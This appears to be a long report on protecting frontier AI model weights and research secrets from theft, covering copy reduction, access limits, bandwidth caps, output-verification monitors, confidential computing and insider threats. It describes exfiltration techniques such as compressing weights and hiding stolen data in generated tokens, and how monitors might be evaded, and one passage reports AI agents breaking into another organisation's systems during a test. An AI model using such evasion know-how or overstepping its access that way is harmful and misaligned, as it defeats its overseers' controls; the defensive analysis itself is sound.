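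It also matters which copies are deleted. Say 45 of the machines are well kept, with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent each, and the other five are forgotten test servers with a yearly risk of 5 per cent each. The total yearly risk is about 26 per cent. Deleting the copies on the five test servers cuts it to about 4 per cent, while deleting the other 45 cuts it only to about 23 per cent.

Deleting copies of the weights isn't enough by itself against a state. If an intelligence service has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into each machine, it still has a 67 per cent chance of breaking into at least one of five. The laboratory also has to guard the remaining machines much better, which it can afford because there are fewer of them. A budget of $5 million a year comes to $100,000 per machine for 50 machines and $1 million per machine for five.

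### Finding the copies

A laboratory can only delete the copies it knows about, so it has to start with an inventory. Copies pile up for ordinary reasons:

| Copy | Why it exists | Cheap remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | A run can resume after a crash | Keep the last few and delete the rest on a schedule |
| Caches on servers | The model loads faster | Clear them when the server moves to other work |
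| Backups | Recovery after a failure or an attack | Keep one or two, encrypted, with the keys elsewhere |
| Extra cloud regions | Faster service and spare capacity | Close the ones with little traffic |
| Researchers' own copies | Experiments | Move the experiment to a central copy |
| Partners' copies | The partner runs the model itself | Offer access through an interface instead |

Late checkpoints and compressed versions belong in the inventory. Late checkpoints can be nearly as capable as the finished model, and RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is cut to four bits, which makes the file a quarter the size of a 16-bit original. A search for very large files will find most full copies but may miss a compressed one that someone has split into pieces.

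At SL2, RAND accepts researchers' copies on other servers if the organisation either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies. The weights sit in a small number of central places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy settings to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, which keeps the number of copies from growing again after a clean-up.

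Backups are a baseline control against ransomware, but each one is another copy of the weights that can be stolen. Encrypting them solves most of this problem, because a thief can't use a backup without its key, and destroying the key effectively deletes the backup even if nobody can find the disk.

The copies that serve customers are the hardest to cut because they bring in revenue. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.6 through three cloud platforms as well as directly, so copies presumably run in several companies' data centres. According to rud.is, the company expects this exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. A laboratory may therefore be adding production copies as fast as it deletes old checkpoints. It should still delete the checkpoints, since they add risk and bring in no revenue.

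### Copies in other people's hands

Both model leaks that RAND cites began with copies the developer had given away. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, described them in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

In 2023 Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model to almost anyone who asked, and it planned to release them publicly later. As Nevo understands it, one person who had the weights published them. In 2024 someone anonymously uploaded Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer.

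The leaks show the risk of handing out copies, because each recipient has its own servers and staff, which the developer's sign-in rules and monitoring don't cover. Mistral could have lost its model this way even if its own offices had been perfectly secure. The leaks are poor evidence of how a thief would fare against a laboratory that guarded its model closely, since neither company did.

A developer that must share its weights can set conditions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners to match the company's own controls, including MFA, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. RAND's SL3 list is stricter and bars all outside services from accessing the weights. Most customers don't need the weights, since they can send requests to a copy that the developer runs.

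### Giving people the model without the file

Anyone who can read the weights file can copy it, but most people who work with a model only need to use it. The public already uses models by sending text in and getting text back, and Nevo argues that laboratories should have their own staff use them the same way.

RAND describes three kinds of interface that would let researchers work without being able to walk off with the weights.

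One approach gives researchers a short list of approved functions that the security team has examined. The simplest runs the model. Two others let a researcher fine-tune the model (train a finished model further) without seeing the weights. One passes data forward through the model and returns the output of its last layer, and the other passes correction signals backward.

Another lets researchers run any code they like on a secure server but limits how much output comes back. RAND suggests up to 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. Someone who spent the whole quota on stealing a one-terabyte model would need about 83 years. Fifty people working together would need about 20 months, though, so the number of accounts matters as well as the size of the quota. (The next section covers limits that hardware enforces on a whole building or network.)

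The last is a room with an isolated computer, where researchers can do anything with the weights but can't bring electronic devices in or out. It is the most flexible option and the most expensive to scale.

The approved functions need careful review, because a harmless-looking one can leak all the weights. A function that returns a single weight by its position in the file would reveal the whole model to anyone who called it for every position. RAND warns that a function that runs the model with any error measure an engineer chooses and returns the score can also leak the weights. Reviewing each function a researcher requests therefore takes some of the security team's time.

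Output limits also cause smaller annoyances, such as a chart sent as a picture using a lot of quota. Nevo suggests sending only the numbers and drawing the chart on the researcher's own computer. He estimates that people can't take in more than about 100 bits per second, so a well-designed limit needn't get in their way.

Existing tools are a bigger obstacle. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) fails all three tests because it reads the full weights. Some researchers say their work requires this access, but others disagree.

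### A second approver, and rights that run out

Some people will still need to reach the weights directly. At Anthropic, an employee who needs this access must sign in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people approve any deliberate copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

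If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking over any one employee's account, and the takeovers are independent, the chance of taking over two particular accounts is 0.25 per cent. This overstates the benefit of requiring a second employee's approval, because the attacker may not need the second account if its owner approves every request.

There is some evidence that people approve requests without checking them carefully. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on how its employees check commands that its AI coding agent wants to run. The checks appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command was harmless and people had stopped being careful. Requests for access to the weights are rarer and more serious, so they should get more attention. But an approver who sees two requests a week will probably read them more closely than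 one who sees 50, which is another reason to cut the number of people who need to ask.

The approval also has to be impossible to bypass. RAND's example is a "force submit" option in the code management system, which would let one person skip the second reviewer for a change to security software. An attacker might also reach the storage directly, without going through the approval system. Testers should look for both weaknesses.

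Access rights that expire shorten the time a stolen account is useful. If an employee holds access for eight hours a week instead of all 168, an account stolen at a random moment has only about a 5 per cent chance of carrying that access. This works well against an OC2 criminal who buys stolen sign-ins, but much less well against an OC3 group that can wait undetected on the employee's laptop until the next approval. Anthropic also makes anyone with a privileged cloud account sign in again every hour.

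Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work. Anthropic has described its approval process but not how many people can request access, and, citing public safety, it removed part of its February note on the control. Its August report still lists two-person approval among ten controls, but according to rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. OpenAI gives even less detail. It now requires stronger protection of weights for work on its Astra and other cyber models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

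### How many people should have access

In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people could reach the weights even at the laboratories that took security most seriously. RAND's limits for SL3 are much lower:

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Any code, with limited output | 100 |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 |
| Permission to make copies | 20 |

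These numbers were among the most disputed in the study. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Nevo argues for giving few people access to the weights, using a calculation like the one for machines. He doubts that any chief executive knows 50 employees well enough to be 98 per cent sure that each is trustworthy, since any of them might be bribed or threatened. Even if one did, the chance that all 50 were trustworthy would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, leaving a 64 per cent chance of a leak.

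The 2 per cent figure is probably too high, at least for any short period. With 300 people it would make a leak all but certain, and the two leaks above came from copies given to outsiders, though an insider's theft could have gone unnoticed. The argument also holds at a much lower figure. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is 26 per cent with 300 people, 5 per cent with 50 and 2 per cent with 20. When the individual risk is this small, the total risk falls almost in proportion to the number of people. These figures again assume that people leak independently, which may not hold because one recruiter may approach several colleagues.

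The argument against limiting access to a few people is that it slows the work. Nevo concedes that laboratories, in some sense, need to give hundreds of people access, including those who develop models, run the infrastructure and study how models work. Suppose a laboratory withdraws 300 people's access to the weights and each loses two hours a week to workarounds. At $150 an hour for 46 weeks a year, that costs about $4.1 million annually. If five engineers at $200,000 a year each build and maintain interfaces that cut the loss to half an hour a week, the total annual cost falls to about $2 million. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a laboratory should build the interfaces before it withdraws access.

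Much of the dispute is about whether the interfaces are good enough. RAND thinks they can ease the conflict significantly. If it is right, a few dozen people could have access to the weights while hundreds go on using the model, and both groups of experts would have most of what they want. They would then disagree mainly about the few kinds of research that may need to read the weights.

Tightening research systems late can delay work, and hourly rates don't account for that delay. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to add isolation, network controls and monitoring, and to strengthen its alignment training. One large run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company was responding to an incident in which its own AI agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a test. It aimed to contain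 models, so only part of the delay is relevant to access. But the limits on who and what can reach a training system are much the same for containing a model as for stopping a thief.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the overhaul also tightened permissions across OpenAI's research systems. A laboratory that sets narrow permissions before a big run starts should avoid some of that delay.

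### Why ideas are harder to gather up

Weights can be kept in a few guarded places because they are one very large file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights can't be isolated this way. They are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. Insights also can't be put behind a narrow interface, since a researcher can run a model without seeing its weights but usually can't build on a technique without knowing it.

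Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. In the formula for a control's benefit, deleting copies of the weights lowers an attack's chance of success, while compartments mostly lower the loss from each success. If 200 researchers all know ten valuable techniques, one leaker can give away all ten. If the researchers are split into ten groups of 20 and each group knows a different one, there are still 200 possible leakers, but each can give away only one technique.

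The drawback is that nobody outside a group can improve its technique, combine it with another or notice that two groups are solving the same problem. OpenAI tried a version of this separation, which it calls tenting, while developing its o1 model in 2024. Only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the policy told the newspaper, and some staff found it almost impossible to work that way. OpenAI later refined the approach but kept the principle.

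Costs rise steeply as attackers become more capable. Against criminals, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly recommend extending ordinary corporate controls and need-to-know rules. Against the most capable states, protecting an insight could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, some of which would take years to prepare. Few insights justify these measures, so a laboratory has to choose a short list to protect before it builds any compartments.

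## Enforcing limits in hardware

A laboratory that has gathered its weights on a few machines still depends on the software on those machines. Firewall rules, approval steps and activity logs all rely on software, and an intruder with full control of a machine can switch off any software running on it. A state may gain that control by exploiting a flaw nobody has reported. At SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore recommends enforcing the most important limits in hardware, so that an intruder can't change them from the server.

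### A cap on outgoing data

Limiting outbound bandwidth slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Sending 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes about 23 days. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model. Even an attacker who had completely taken over those servers might then be unable to get the weights out.

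A cap on outgoing data has to sit outside the server it limits, for example in a small device on the only cable leading out. Rinberg, a Harvard researcher who studies these limits, argues that a cap is unusually easy to check because it needs fewer than 200 lines of code or is set by the capacity of the wire itself. The cap protects only the connection it sits on, so the laboratory also has to close every other connection. A cap also does not stop someone from carrying data out on a disk.

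A thief can compress a model's weights before sending them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small open model about 16-fold. After extra training on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its developer had used, the model had lost only 1.6 per cent on a general-knowledge test. Thieves can use such extreme compression because they have time to repair the model, whereas a company serving customers needs a model that runs quickly straight away.

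The test model had only 1.5 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. Brown and colleagues think larger models may shrink even further, perhaps more than 100-fold. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and they haven't shown that a restored large model works as well.

This is how long a 2-terabyte model takes to leave under different caps:

| Cap | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | 16 times smaller (125 GB) |
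|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 35 hours |
| 0.1 MB per second | 231 days | 58 days | 14 days |

A laboratory should therefore set its cap by the smallest copy worth stealing. A slower theft gives the security team more time to notice. If the team has, for illustration, a 5 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs 23 days succeeds about 31 per cent of the time, and one who needs 35 hours succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. Cutting the cap to 0.1 megabytes per second lowers the chance of successfully stealing the smallest copy to about 48 per cent.

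Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress and to mark them so the owner can prove where a stolen copy came from. They found the marks cheap and reasonably robust. A mark could help a developer sue a company that used its model, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

### Anthropic's published caps

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. The controls can block unusual outgoing traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. To set the limits, it also had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect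 intruders.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described the caps more modestly, as making theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". According to rud.is, they were still on the list in August, and they may be among the controls whose caveats the company redacted. Anthropic has never published the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many days the caps would add to a theft. The February report calls them "network-level restrictions", which leaves unclear whether they would still work if an intruder controlled the network equipment.

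### Stolen data hidden in answers

A cap on outbound traffic has to allow the traffic customers need, and a thief can use that traffic to send out stolen data. A language model picks each token partly at random from several plausible ones, so a compromised server could choose tokens that encode the data in its answers to an accomplice posing as a customer. Filters that look for strange messages would probably miss the hidden data because the text reads normally.

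The laboratory can catch this by rerunning some of the requests on a separate, trusted computer. If the laboratory sets and records the random numbers used to generate each answer, the rerun should produce almost exactly the same tokens. Rounding differences between runs cause a few mismatches even without tampering, so the thief has to make any altered tokens look like those mismatches.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this on open models of up to about 30 billion weights. On the largest, a thief trying to stay undetected could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, and the check wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of honest tokens. They estimate that the check would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic from about one day to more than 200. The computer only needs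 to check a random sample, and it can typically process a finished answer 3 to 10 times as fast as the model wrote it.

These results assume that the checking computer and the logs can be trusted, that the thief can't predict which answers the laboratory will check, and that there is no other way to get data out. An intelligence service would try to make one of those assumptions false before it tried to evade the statistical checks.

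Turning the check into a working alarm proved harder. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried an alarm that sounded at the first token the 2025 rule called dangerous. It went off on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed the simpler of their two attacks completely. (The 2025 study had left open how to combine evidence from many answers.)

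Their own test adds up weak evidence across answers. On four models it caught the simpler attack in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 checked answers, with no false alarms. A laboratory that checks 1 per cent of its answers would send roughly 600 to 1,400 before the alarm sounds, which a busy service would do very quickly. The test guarantees a less than 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, but only while the model, the software and the mix of requests stay the same. A laboratory that updates its software every week may have to recalibrate every week.

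An attacker who knows the random numbers can hide a leak better. On one model, the test caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but on another it caught none, even at 0.030. At 0.03 bits per token, a service sending a terabyte of text a day would take about three years to leak a 1-terabyte model, assuming four bytes of text per token and an attacker who controls every answer. Compressing the model 16-fold would cut that to about two months.

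### The dispute over caps

Experts disagree about how much a cap protects servers that answer the public. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap just high enough to serve customers would therefore delay theft of the model by only about a day. A commenter on the same page put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes for a single data centre, which leads to much the same conclusion.

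Splitting the traffic across data centres helps a little. If ten data centres each send a tenth of a terabyte a day, a thief who has broken into one needs ten days to steal a 1-terabyte model. But a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a day.

Another commenter objected that a thief who used the whole cap would have to block every customer's answer for a day, and that somebody would notice. Rinberg agrees. A careful thief would use only the headroom that a cap needs for busy periods. With a cap 25 per cent above normal traffic, sending a terabyte through the headroom would take four days. In Rinberg's view, the cap turns a theft that could take minutes into one that takes days, and monitoring has to catch it in that time.

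Caps can also interfere with legitimate work. If a cap leaves too little headroom, the company has to refuse customers when demand peaks, and a service that sends images or video needs far more bandwidth than one that sends text. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a hardware-enforced cap only where the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where they aren't. The draft's cap applies to internal systems on an isolated network that serves no outside customers, which removes most of the conflict with sales.

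The cap would still disrupt research, because any transfer above it would have to travel on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible. The draft suggests ways to send less, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or sending only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside carry it out. It gives no figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

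Compressing the answers would let a laboratory tighten the cap without refusing anyone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model compressed text about twice as well when it was adapted to the text's topic. According to Rinberg, this reduced real chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their original size, which would extend one day of protection to about 11 days. Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly reduced maths and coding answers to about 3 per cent.

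In the most extreme version, a small model generates ten yes-or-no questions for the large model, and only the answers leave the boundary. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Customers would often get a worse answer than they had paid for, and Rinberg says the method isn't ready for real use.

### Keys that never leave the device

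Neither caps nor output checks can protect a small secret. An encryption key is typically 256 bits, which would fit in about 30 ordinary answers at 0.03 bits per token. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to decrypt it.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them internally. Other machines send it data to decrypt or sign, and it returns the result without revealing the key. An intruder on one of those machines can misuse the module while the access lasts but can't steal the key. This protection would have mattered when Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft, which has since moved its token-signing keys into such modules.

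This protection is cheap. Two modules, one of them a spare, cost about $26,000 a year at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour each. But a module can't distinguish between a request from the program that is supposed to run the model and one from an intruder on the same server. If it decrypts the weights for that server, the intruder can read them from memory.

### Releasing keys only to verified code

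With confidential computing, the chip keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the machine's administrators and the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. The weights have to be readable somewhere, because computing directly on encrypted data is still far too slow for large models.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a laboratory can make sure that only approved software ever gets the key to the weights. The process is called attestation:

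1. The server starts the protected area, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in it, including the low-level code that started the machine.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key of its own. This hardware root of trust lets others verify the machine's identity and software.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
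4. If both match, the service releases the decryption key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights there.

An intruder who changes the software changes its fingerprint, so the altered software never receives the key. The laboratory still has to examine the approved software closely, because a flaw in it can leak the weights from inside the protected area. It also has to guard the list of approved software, since anyone who can add a program to that list can get the key.

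This lets a developer run its model in a cloud company's data centre without trusting the cloud company's staff with the weights, which is useful for a model sold through several clouds. It protects the weights only inside the protected area, so an attacker could still steal them from an unencrypted backup elsewhere.

AI chips complicate the design because the weights have to travel from the main processor to the chip. Some chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode, so the main processor and the AI chip can each have a protected area and encrypt what passes between them. In a stricter design, the main processor passes along encrypted weights that only the AI chip can decrypt.

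Running a chip in protected mode slows it only slightly. In 2024 Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, found that the H100's protected mode slowed typical language model requests by less than 7 per cent. It had almost no effect on large models writing long answers, because most of the delay comes from encrypting data moving to and from the chip. NVIDIA advertises nearly the same speed with and without protection for its later Blackwell chips. Both companies have a commercial interest in these results, and tests of one model answering requests are weak evidence about training across thousands of chips, which exchange data constantly.

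### Attacks by someone in the room

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on confidential computing that used a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Brief physical access, then control of the server's software | Intel and AMD protections on servers with the older DDR4 memory |
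| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software | An Intel protection on DDR4, including the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software | Newer Intel and AMD protections on DDR5 memory |

The TEE.fail team also used the signing keys it had recovered to undermine NVIDIA's protected mode, which relies on the main processor's attestation. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues likewise note that commercial vendors exclude such attacks from their threat models.

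All the equipment fits within RAND's OC1 budget, but the access needed keeps amateurs out. An attacker has to open the right server in a guarded building and also control its software. A bribed data-centre technician working with a hacker could do both, so the attack is realistic for OC4 and perhaps for a well-placed OC3 group. The cost of confidential computing therefore includes locks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on these servers alone.

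If the key service trusts any genuine processor, an attacker can also extract a signing key from a server bought on the open market and use it remotely to pose as a protected machine. The laboratory can cheaply remove most of this risk by releasing keys only to chips it has registered and keeps in buildings it controls.

### What the SL5 draft asks of AI chips

RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 if it meets three conditions, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise. The protected area must withstand physical attack, the key to the weights must be created and kept inside it, and only audited and signed code may run there. Products that exclude physical attack from their guarantees don't meet the first condition.

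The SL5 draft of March 2026 goes further and treats the AI chip as its own security domain, able to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around it. It asks for these features, which it found missing from chips then on sale:

| Requirement | What current chips lacked |
|---|---|
| The chip itself decides which memory the main processor may read | On NVIDIA's Blackwell, this depends on the main processor's protected area |
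| The chip itself checks that all code is signed | Blackwell depends on the main processor for this too |
| Protection against physical tampering for the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted | Vendors exclude physical attacks |
| A way to stop an attacker from combining approved operations to leak the weights | Current designs have no mechanism for it |

The draft also requires each chip to have an identity key built in at the factory, to accept only firmware signed by its maker, and to encrypt everything it sends to other chips.

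The requirement in the last row of the table is probably the hardest to meet. A sequence of individually harmless chip operations can copy the weights to somewhere the attacker can read. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. A laboratory could instead merge its operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them leaks the weights, alone or together. It wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but its engineers would have more complicated software to maintain. The draft lists as open questions whether either approach works for research as well as for serving customers, and whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

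A laboratory can't add missing hardware features to a chip after delivery. Thiergart and colleagues say these features take years to develop, so buyers have to press for them while the vendor is still designing the chip.

### What each tier justifies

The costs below are illustrative and assume that running the model costs $100 million a year, that an engineer costs $200,000, and that the laboratory rechecks 5 per cent of the model's answers at a fifth of the original computing cost.

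| Control | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key storage | Two rented modules and a quarter of an engineer | $76,000 |
| Outbound cap | Five engineers in the first year, then one | $1 million, then $200,000 |
| Output checking | Extra computing and two engineers | $1.4 million |
| Confidential computing | A 1 to 7 per cent slowdown and five engineers | $2 million to $8 million |

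Against OC1 and OC2, only key storage is clearly worth buying for its own sake. These attackers seldom reach the servers that hold the weights if the baseline controls work, but key storage also protects backups and sign-in systems.

The cap on outbound data is worth its cost from OC3 upwards. A syndicate that has broken into a server still has to get terabytes out, which takes long enough that the security team has days to find the intrusion. An insider who can only send data over the network faces the same delay. Confidential computing helps against a rogue administrator at a cloud company, but a laboratory mainly worried about OC3 should first finish reducing the number of copies and access rights, since that costs less and also protects against its own staff.

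A laboratory needs all four controls against OC4. With the $1 billion loss assumed earlier and one serious attempt a year, confidential computing at $8 million pays for itself if it lowers the state's chance of success by 0.8 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether it does, but it would force the state to find a flaw in a small body of audited code or get someone into the server room, instead of taking over an ordinary operating system. The cap is the better first purchase because it costs less and still works if the state has a zero-day that defeats the other controls.

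OC5 operations have the money and the people to attack the chips themselves, including at the factory. No product on sale when the draft came out met its hardware requirements, so a laboratory aiming for SL5 should be writing those requirements into its chip contracts now.

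## Guarding against insiders

Hardware limits can hold even when an intruder controls the server, but some employees must be able to change those limits, approve the code and unlock the server room. An insider is someone with legitimate access who steals what the organisation is guarding, or leaks it deliberately or by accident. An insider programme uses vetting, monitoring, reporting and two-person rules to guard against them.

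### Four kinds of insider

| Kind | Who is behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Nobody, though any tier can exploit the slip | A researcher describes an unpublished technique at a conference |
| Disgruntled or self-serving | The insider alone (OC3) | An engineer copies files before joining a rival |
| Bribed or coerced | An OC3 industrial spy, or a state | An employee sells secrets, or gives in to threats against family |
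| Planted | Almost always a state | An operative gets hired under a false name |

Careless insiders cause the most incidents. In a 2025 survey of 349 organisations, the Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, attributed 55 per cent of insider incidents to negligence, 25 per cent to malice and 20 per cent to stolen credentials. (A seller of insider-monitoring software paid for the survey.)

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about algorithmic insights rated obtaining them through people as highly feasible for all five attacker tiers. An amateur with $1,000 can't break into a hardened server, but might learn something useful from a talkative researcher over drinks.

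Defences against outsiders mostly miss insiders because an insider's sign-in is genuine and opening sensitive files is often part of the job. In a 2011 research review for the security company Symantec, the psychologists Shaw and Stock found that about three-quarters of insiders who stole intellectual property took material they had permission to use.

A state can bribe an insider for far less than the damage that follows. Peter Williams, a former executive at the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). Prosecutors said he sold at least eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker for a promised payment of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that his employer lost $35 million. The US later sanctioned the broker's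 network (Baker McKenzie, *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*, 2026).

North Korea plants staff on a large scale, mainly to collect their wages. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers use 68 stolen identities to get remote jobs at 309 US companies. She kept company laptops running at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme earned about $17 million. A worker who wants only a salary may do the job well, but North Korea's intelligence services could still use that worker's account.

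### What Google missed for 19 months

The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's defences, including guards, cameras, badge-controlled floors, two-factor sign-in and a system that monitored data leaving the network. Only staff who needed the secrets for their work could open them. Google also automatically compared badge records with sign-in locations to find accounts in use from the wrong place.

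Ding started work in May 2019 and made his first illicit upload in May 2022. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By May 2023 he had taken more than 1,000 files, about twice as many as prosecutors counted in their first indictment in 2024. Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its technology chief, and he later founded his own company in China.

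Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and even then it did not discover his earlier uploads. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

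Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had pitched his company at an investor conference in Beijing in November. It then searched his network history and found the year of uploads. Its camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this to make it look as if he was at the office.

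Google's logs therefore contained a record of the theft for 19 months. If Google had searched them fully on 8 December, when Ding signed his statement, it would have exposed him three weeks earlier.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of theft and economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge kept the seven theft counts but threw out the seven espionage counts, because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to benefit China's government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, the theft got past the controls of one of the world's richest technology companies for a year and a half.

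Ding received a light punishment of one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

### The parts of a programme, cheapest first

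The costs below are illustrative and are for a hypothetical laboratory of 2,000 people, 100 of whom administer systems or can access the weights. Time costs $150 an hour for those 100 and $100 for everyone else.

| Part | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaver procedures and access reviews | Two hours for each of 300 leavers; four hours a year for each of 200 managers | $140,000 |
| Monitoring of sensitive actions | One analyst at $200,000, using existing logs | $200,000 |
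| Reporting channel | One investigator at $200,000; an hour's training for everyone | $400,000 |
| Background checks | $100 for each of 300 new hires; $5,500 for each of the 100 | $580,000 in the first year |
| Two-person rules | 15 minutes of a colleague's time for two requests a week from each of the 100; a second person in one room staffed day and night | $1.3 million |
| Continuing vetting | Five counterintelligence staff at $350,000; a new $5,500 check on each of the 100 every 13 months | $2.3 million |

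Leaver procedures close accounts on the last day, collect devices and check what the person copied recently. Shaw and Stock found that more than half of the thieves took material within a month of leaving, and that about 65 per cent had already accepted a job elsewhere or started a company. Anthony Levandowski copied 9.7 gigabytes of confidential files before he left Google's self-driving car division in 2016, according to CTech. Apple alleges in a lawsuit that a former engineer got into its internal systems after leaving, according to Fox Business' *Apple accuses OpenAI of telling recruits to bring Apple prototypes to interviews*. A 30-day check would have missed nearly everything Ding took, so checking at least two years of uploads seems sensible for anyone who had access to valuable secrets. Access reviews withdraw rights that people no longer use, which also reduces the number of possible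 insiders.

An analyst can't watch everything 2,000 people do, so monitoring should concentrate on a few actions, such as uploads to personal accounts, bulk copying and changes to an outbound bandwidth limit. This catches insiders who act hastily. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 sent a laptop to a new remote engineer who was in fact a North Korean operative, and malware began loading almost as soon as the laptop was switched on. KnowBe4's software raised an alert, and its staff cut the machine off within about 25 minutes. Monitoring is much weaker against someone who photographs a screen or memorises an idea.

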